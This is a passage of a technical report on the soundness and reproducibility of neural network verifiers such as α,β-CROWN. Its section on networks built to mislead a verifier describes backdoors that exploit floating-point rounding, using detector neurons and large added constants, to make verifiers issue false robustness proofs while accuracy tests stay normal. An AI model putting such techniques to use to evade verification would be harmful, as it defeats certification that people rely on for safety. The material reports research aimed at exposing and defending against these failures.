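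When the order of additions is unknown, a verifier might try to find the order that gives the lowest result. Adding the largest terms first does not always produce it. In single precision, summing 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 gives 2²⁴ + 6 if the largest term is added first, but 2²⁴ + 4 if the small terms are added first. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

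A verifier doesn't need to find the worst order of operations, because the general error bound holds for every order. In 2025, Szász and colleagues knew of no practically sound verifier for environments where the order varies. Murray's method has since provided one for fully connected networks with ReLU and similar activations, as long as the hardware follows the standard rounding rules.

Another approach is to use general software verifiers to check the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that these tools do not scale well to large networks, so some practitioners instead use infinite-precision models, which are unsound for the real program.

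### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who controls a network's weights can amplify the effects of rounding errors at will. Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a backdoor, a hidden part of a network that changes its outputs under a chosen condition. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier, particularly in its integer-programming solver. When they repeated the attack, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly produced false proofs. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, did not when run in double precision.

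Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that respond to the deployment environment. They added a detector neuron, which sums constants, to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Depending on the sum, the network either works normally or shifts every answer to a neighbouring class, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

The simplest detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The results of three others depend on the order of addition. The team ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The team also ran ten verifier configurations on all four networks, using the first 100 test images. The table counts a configuration as misled if it proved at least one image robust.

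| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | single or double precision, as the attacker chose | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

β-CROWN failed on the precision backdoor and on Order 2 and Order 3, with the same results on a CPU and a GPU. In PyTorch on the GPU, the Order 1 network got almost every image wrong with a batch of 1 and worked normally with a batch of 10. A developer who tested it only with the larger batch would have seen nothing wrong.

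The Order 3 result is less serious in practice, because none of the eight environments added the numbers in an order that triggered the backdoor. The paper argues that a practically sound verifier should cover such orders anyway, since the orders a complex system might use are hard to list.

One of the failures produced proofs that were false even for the network in exact arithmetic, which is the network verifiers are meant to cover. The test ran β-CROWN in single precision and used a reversed precision backdoor, which makes the network misbehave in double precision. The detector's exact sum is 1, the same as in double precision, so the network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic. β-CROWN still proved images robust.

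Murray used a less conspicuous method, which adds a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant rounds away much of the detail in the neurons' original values. Murray did the same to two other classifiers with constants of three and four million.

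| Classifier | Proofs shown to be false | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 370 | 7.9% |

The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The false proofs are for real test images at the standard radii, and their true counts may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. Murray's own verifier, which includes the error bound, proved nothing for the altered networks.

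All these attacks require someone to alter the network deliberately, which is a realistic concern if an applicant buys a network from a supplier or has a strong interest in passing. An authority could look for extreme constants, and Szász and colleagues admit that their backdoors are easy to spot. They also suggest spreading the large weights over several layers, which would make inspection less reliable. For a network that its developers trained honestly, the attacks show that false proofs are possible but provide little evidence of how likely they are.

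### α,β-CROWN without its counterexample search

Tests by Tsao and Talbot produced false proofs on networks that nobody had designed to exploit rounding. These were the nine queries on which they also tested JET. They come from SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks. α,β-CROWN timed out on all six of the larger ones and gave these results on the three small ones:

| Query | Correct answer | α,β-CROWN on CPU | α,β-CROWN on GPU |
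|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | violated | verified (false) | verified (false) |
| Small 2 | verified | unknown | unknown |
| Small 3 | violated | verified (false) | unknown |

PyRAT's GPU version gave false proofs on the same two queries. NeuralSAT and Marabou gave no wrong answers.

The benchmark is unusually sensitive to rounding because its counterexamples are isolated points, and few practical safety properties fail only at single points. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample must make the network's second output zero or less, and that this output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. Since the network is continuous, the second output at each counterexample is exactly 0, so any error that makes it look slightly positive hides the counterexample.

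Tsao and Talbot had also turned off the initial counterexample search so they could compare the solving methods alone. With its competition settings, which include that search and integer programming, α,β-CROWN solved the whole benchmark in 2025 without a wrong answer. This is a good reason to leave the search on for certification, since finding a counterexample early prevents a false proof, although failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

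Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to floating-point errors, but their experiment does not establish that rounding was the cause. They report no runs at higher precision for comparison, and a program that treated a bound of exactly 0 as a proof would make the same mistake in exact arithmetic. They describe their results as preliminary.

On a set of equations with sines and cosines, three of the six values in Gurobi's solution lay outside the intervals computed by a rigorous solver, by at most a few hundred-trillionths. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but differences of that size would affect only queries decided by extremely small margins.

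### How VNN-COMP 2026 judges counterexamples

When two tools disagree, VNN-COMP accepts the answer supported by a valid counterexample. It previously allowed a counterexample's inputs to fall outside their bounds by a small tolerance, which could change the answer to a query. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x and x ≤ 0.99995, the property f > 0 is true. But an input tolerance of 0.0001 would allow x = 1.00004, where f is negative, as a counterexample.

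The 2026 rules removed this tolerance. Ladner and colleagues recomputed every output with version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored the outputs the tools submitted.

| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Points | Can it refute a rival's "verified"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets the specification exactly | meets it exactly | 10 | yes |
| meets the specification exactly | misses it by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
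| meets the specification exactly | misses it by more | −150 | no |
| breaks the specification | any | −150 | no |

The second row covers a tool that finds a counterexample near the boundary and evaluates it slightly differently from ONNX Runtime. The organisers don't penalise the tool, because the counterexample may be valid in exact arithmetic. They also don't count the counterexample against a rival tool that reports a proof, because the proof may be correct.

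The organisers say that these rules make the classification reproducible for the competition but do not make validity independent of the implementation. For example, suppose the five-term sum is the network's margin at a submitted input, and a counterexample requires a margin of zero or less. The exact margin is −2⁻²⁵, so the counterexample is valid for the exact network. A program that adds from left to right gets 2⁻²⁴, which puts the counterexample in the second row, while one that adds the small terms first gets −2⁻²⁴, which puts it in the first. The classification can therefore depend on the program, even though everyone who uses the same program gets the same result.

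The reference environment isn't completely fixed either. The recomputation ran on the CPU of whichever machine type each team chose, and a numerical library may use different instructions on different processors.

For a ReLU network, a program could compute the output at one input using exact fractions. This would settle whether a counterexample is valid for the exact network, but not for the deployed one. This method would not work for functions such as the sigmoid, whose values are generally not fractions. An authority with a borderline counterexample should run it on the software and hardware that will go into service, because safety depends on how the network behaves there.

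### How often false proofs occur in ordinary use

Nobody appears to have measured how often α,β-CROWN proves false properties in ordinary use. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. They list one other result as either incorrect or missing its counterexample. They don't give the cause, so it may not have been a false proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the same bounding library, had 14 such results, also unexplained. Most of the competition's errors came from Agate, a new tool, which had 955. Its developer reports that a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid, a problem unrelated to rounding.

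These counts could miss false proofs, because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Such a counterexample is unlikely on some benchmarks. The proposers removed most queries for which an attack could find a counterexample from the vision transformer benchmark, and they warn that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound verifiers. Two benchmarks in the main track, SoundnessBench with 60 queries and SAT ReLU with 100, were designed to test soundness. Both are synthetic, so error rates on them may not apply to ordinary networks.

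The closest measurement on a practical task comes from early tests of Marabou's proofs. About one leaf in 19,000 failed the check, but none of those leaves contained a counterexample. Marabou uses linear programming on a CPU, so the rate for a GPU verifier could be quite different.

There is even less evidence on variation between runs. The false proofs described here come from rounding in general, and most would recur on a repeat run. No published experiment appears to show a GPU verifier proving a false property on one run and failing to prove it on the next only because the order of addition changed. The five-term sum shows this can happen with atomic additions, but how often it happens in a real search is unknown.

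## Whether a verdict that depends on a time limit is reproducible

Two runs with identical arithmetic can return different verdicts if the time limit is in seconds. Suppose α,β-CROWN needs 9,800 batches to prove a property and the limit is 1,000 seconds. At 10 batches per second, it finishes after 980 seconds and returns "verified". If another job slows the machine to 9.7 batches per second, the proof would take about 1,010 seconds, so the verifier reaches the limit first and returns "unknown".

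Verdicts alone don't show why two machines disagree. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* attributes the differences between machines in the 2025 competition to floating-point errors, but a slower machine can also time out on a property that a faster one proves.

### The chance that two runs disagree

If a query's running time is normally distributed with a mean of 980 seconds and a standard deviation of 49 seconds (5% of the mean), a limit of 1,000 seconds is 20/49, or about 0.41, standard deviations above the mean. Each run then has a probability of about 0.34 of timing out. Two independent runs disagree if exactly one of them times out, which has probability 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.45.

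| Limit (seconds) | One run times out | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 980 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1,050 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1,100 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

An authority would probably repeat the run on its own machine. If that machine is 10% slower and has the same relative spread in run times, its mean run time is 1,078 seconds and 93% of its runs exceed the 1,000-second limit. The authority's verdict would then differ from the applicant's more than 60% of the time.

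Repeating the run a few times helps much less than raising the limit by 10%. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the paper on the verifier NeuralSAT, reports the median result of three runs for each query. In the example, the median of three runs exceeds 1,000 seconds with probability 0.27, and two such medians fall on opposite sides of 1,000 seconds with probability 0.39.

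Real running times may not follow a bell curve, since changing a single split can multiply the size of the search tree. If the times were more spread out, runs could reach different verdicts over a wider range of time limits.

### What the seconds include

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The limit for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues explain that the whole benchmark has six hours available. At 116 seconds each, its 186 queries would take just under six hours. The limit therefore comes from the competition's time budget and has no connection with aircraft safety.

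Part of the time goes into starting the program. To correct for this, the organisers run every tool on trivial networks and take its shortest time as its start-up time. They use this figure only to adjust the time limits, since faster answers earn no extra points. Start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and α,β-CROWN's was 5.6 seconds.

The correction makes the competition fairer to tools that start slowly, but it uses only one constant for each tool. If α,β-CROWN takes 8 seconds to start on a busy machine, the 2.4 seconds beyond its constant count against the query. A large network may also take longer to load than a trivial one. The correction does not adjust for search speed, which depends on the hardware. Teams could choose between two GPU machines, one with a V100 and 8 processor cores and one with an A10G and 32 cores.

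Outside the competition, the same number of seconds can mean different things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to study parts of networks, allows 45 seconds of branch and bound for each query. *abCROWN*, a manual page from ADA Research, describes a program that runs the verifier automatically. The program gives α,β-CROWN a default branch-and-bound limit of 600 seconds, but it times the whole run, starting the clock after it reads the property file. An outer limit ends the process after 720 seconds. The program would accept a proof that the verifier returned after 650 seconds.

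The program also records "unknown" if the verifier crashes. An authority that finds "unknown" in a log therefore needs to know the reason, because a crash has to be fixed, while a run that timed out may only need more time.

### Settings that depend on the clock

A verifier can also change its method based on elapsed time, before it reaches the limit. α,β-CROWN has two time-based settings, one for tighter bounds and one for a new search for counterexamples, and both apply when it splits the input box. The verifier's developers used both for ACAS Xu, and MathWorks reproduces their settings from a 2023 configuration file.

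| Time | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| up to 20 seconds | computes quick CROWN bounds and uses a simple splitting rule |
| after 20 seconds | tunes α to tighten the bounds and chooses splits by score |
| after 80 seconds | also searches for counterexamples by gradient steps |
| 116 seconds | reaches the 2026 competition limit |

A machine that handles 50 batches per second in the quick phase completes 1,000 batches before the switch, while one that handles 40 completes 800. The slower machine might finish with a smaller tree, because it starts using the tighter bounds earlier in the search.

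The MathWorks options page prints "108 seconds" as the default for both settings, which would put the switch just 8 seconds before the ACAS Xu limit. The intended value is probably 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, with the superscript lost, since the page also prints "108" and "109" as default batch sizes, where powers of ten make more sense. AIMMS's *Improve Start Time* describes a similar option in integer-programming software, which makes the solver stop improving its bound after a set time and concentrate on finding better solutions. Its default is 10¹⁰⁰ seconds. In practice, defaults this large turn the switch off. An applicant can avoid the ambiguity by writing both values into the configuration file.

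The time limit can affect the search from the start. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on two fully connected networks with a limit of 600 seconds. The verifier spent the first 40% of that time, 240 seconds, tightening bounds by integer programming. If the share stays at 40%, a limit of 1,200 seconds would extend this stage to 480 seconds. The longer run would then be a different search, and a query proved after 300 seconds in the shorter run could take longer to prove.

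### How many queries run out of time

For a new benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Each had 10,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (about 5%) timed out. The last column below adds the timeouts to the proofs, which gives the highest share of queries that α,β-CROWN could prove with a longer limit.

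| Images and radius | Network | Timed out | Proved robust | Proved or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 6.58% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 14.33% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 1.34% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 1.32% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 2.36% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 4.01% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

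Timeouts can change which network looks safer. In the first two rows, the standard network leads by almost 6 percentage points, but the wide one could overtake it if most of its timeouts turned out to be provable. Excluding timeouts would shrink the lead to 0.3 points, with 70.7% for the standard network and 70.4% for the wide one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* excludes timeouts from its robustness statistics, which is unlikely to change much there because its main experiments had timeout rates of only 1% to 5%.

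These rates do not show how many verdicts could change between runs. A query that timed out might have needed one more second or much longer. Some solved queries may also have finished just within the limit and would time out on a slower run. Kaulen sorted the queries by running time to select 60 for the competition, but the slowest group of solved queries spans 100 to 1,000 seconds, so it does not show how many finished near the limit.

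In earlier experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 5,785 of 7,519 queries across eleven benchmarks with a limit of 600 seconds. The share left unsolved ranged from 0.1% to 61%, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark with the highest unsolved share, each of the three verifiers tested took more than 10 seconds on only 11 to 15 of the queries it solved, out of 500 in total, so few of the proofs there can have been close to the limit.

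The team also trained a model to predict, every 10 seconds, whether a run would finish in time. Stopping a run once its predicted chance of timing out reached 99% lost only 17 of α,β-CROWN's 5,785 answers. Runs that would finish just before or after the limit should be hard to predict, so this result suggests that most timeouts were far from a solution. However, one of the model's inputs is the time taken by the latest batch, so a busy machine could change the decision to stop and make the verdict harder to reproduce.

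General software verifiers show a different pattern in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which ran them on neural network code with a 900-second limit. They returned nearly all their wrong verdicts in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the full 900 seconds. If the spread were perfectly even, 5% of the correct verdicts would arrive in the last 45 seconds, and a modest slowdown would push them past the limit. Counting the fragile verdicts therefore requires the running times of the tool and queries in question.

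### Limits that count work

Several solvers already offer work limits. CPLEX has a deterministic time limit, measured in units of work called ticks. Gurobi's work limit uses work units, each corresponding very roughly to one second. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, has a resource limit, which caps a counter that rises as the solver carries out basic operations. On the same machine with the same software and settings, such a limit is meant to stop the solver at the same point even if another job slows it down.

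α,β-CROWN already works this way on a small scale. auto_LiRPA limits the tuning of each bound by a number of steps, not by seconds. A cap on the number of batches would extend the principle to the whole search. In the opening example, a cap of 10,000 batches would give "verified" on both machines, after 980 seconds on one and 1,010 on the other. With 64 subproblems per batch and 50 tuning steps for each, the cap would allow at most 32 million bound computations in the main loop.

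A cap removes the effect of speed but leaves other sources of variation:

- **Rounding can still change the search tree.** In the earlier example of two nearly equal branching scores, one run bounded 5 subproblems and the other 11. A cap of 8 would give "verified" in the first run and "unknown" in the second.
- **Clock-based settings still apply.** The user has to turn them off or replace the seconds with a number of batches.
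- **Outside solvers need their own work limits.** Otherwise a busy machine still affects how far Gurobi tightens the limits l and u.
- **The unit can change its meaning.** A batch of 64 contains less work than a batch of 1,000, and a new software version may make more progress per subproblem.

Users can't know in advance how long a given amount of work will take, so they will probably want a limit in seconds as a safeguard. A time limit is harmless if it is generous and the log distinguishes "reached the cap" from "ran out of time". An authority should be able to reproduce the first result, but the second depends on how fast a particular machine ran that day.

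### "Verified" followed by "unknown"

Whether this sequence is a failure to reproduce depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean. On one view it isn't a failure, because the original proof is still valid. VNN-COMP's scoring is consistent with this view, since it penalises wrong answers but not timeouts.

On the opposite view, the time limit is part of the query, so the same query should always get the same answer. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as a function of four inputs: the network, the set of permitted inputs, the set that should contain the outputs, and the time limit. A function always returns the same answer for the same inputs, so under this definition a different second verdict is a failure, and an authority that asked for the same result has good reason to object. But the machine's speed also affects the answer, and it is not one of the four inputs.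 The description is accurate only if the machine and its load also count as inputs, or if the limit is on the amount of work instead of time and the search is deterministic.

For certification, it makes more sense to treat the second run as an unfinished check and look at how long the first one took. If the original proof took 980 seconds, a timeout at 1,000 is unsurprising and gives almost no reason to doubt the proof. If the original took 5 seconds and the repeated run is still searching after 1,000, a busy machine is an unlikely explanation. The settings or software may have changed, the search may have taken a much slower path, or the first proof may have been false. An authority can tell the two cases apart only if the applicant records the running time and the number of batches. It could then allow the repeated run several times the original amount of work before drawing a conclusion.

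An "unknown" should not reassure the applicant either, because verifiers often return it for false properties. *SoundnessBench* includes a small network with several properties known to be false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for between 55.6% and 66.7% of them, depending on the random seed, so it found a counterexample to at least one property with some seeds but not others. It timed out on the same network's remaining queries with all five seeds, so those verdicts were reproducible but gave no information about whether the properties hold.

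A certificate saved from the successful run makes the original deadline irrelevant, because nobody has to repeat the search.
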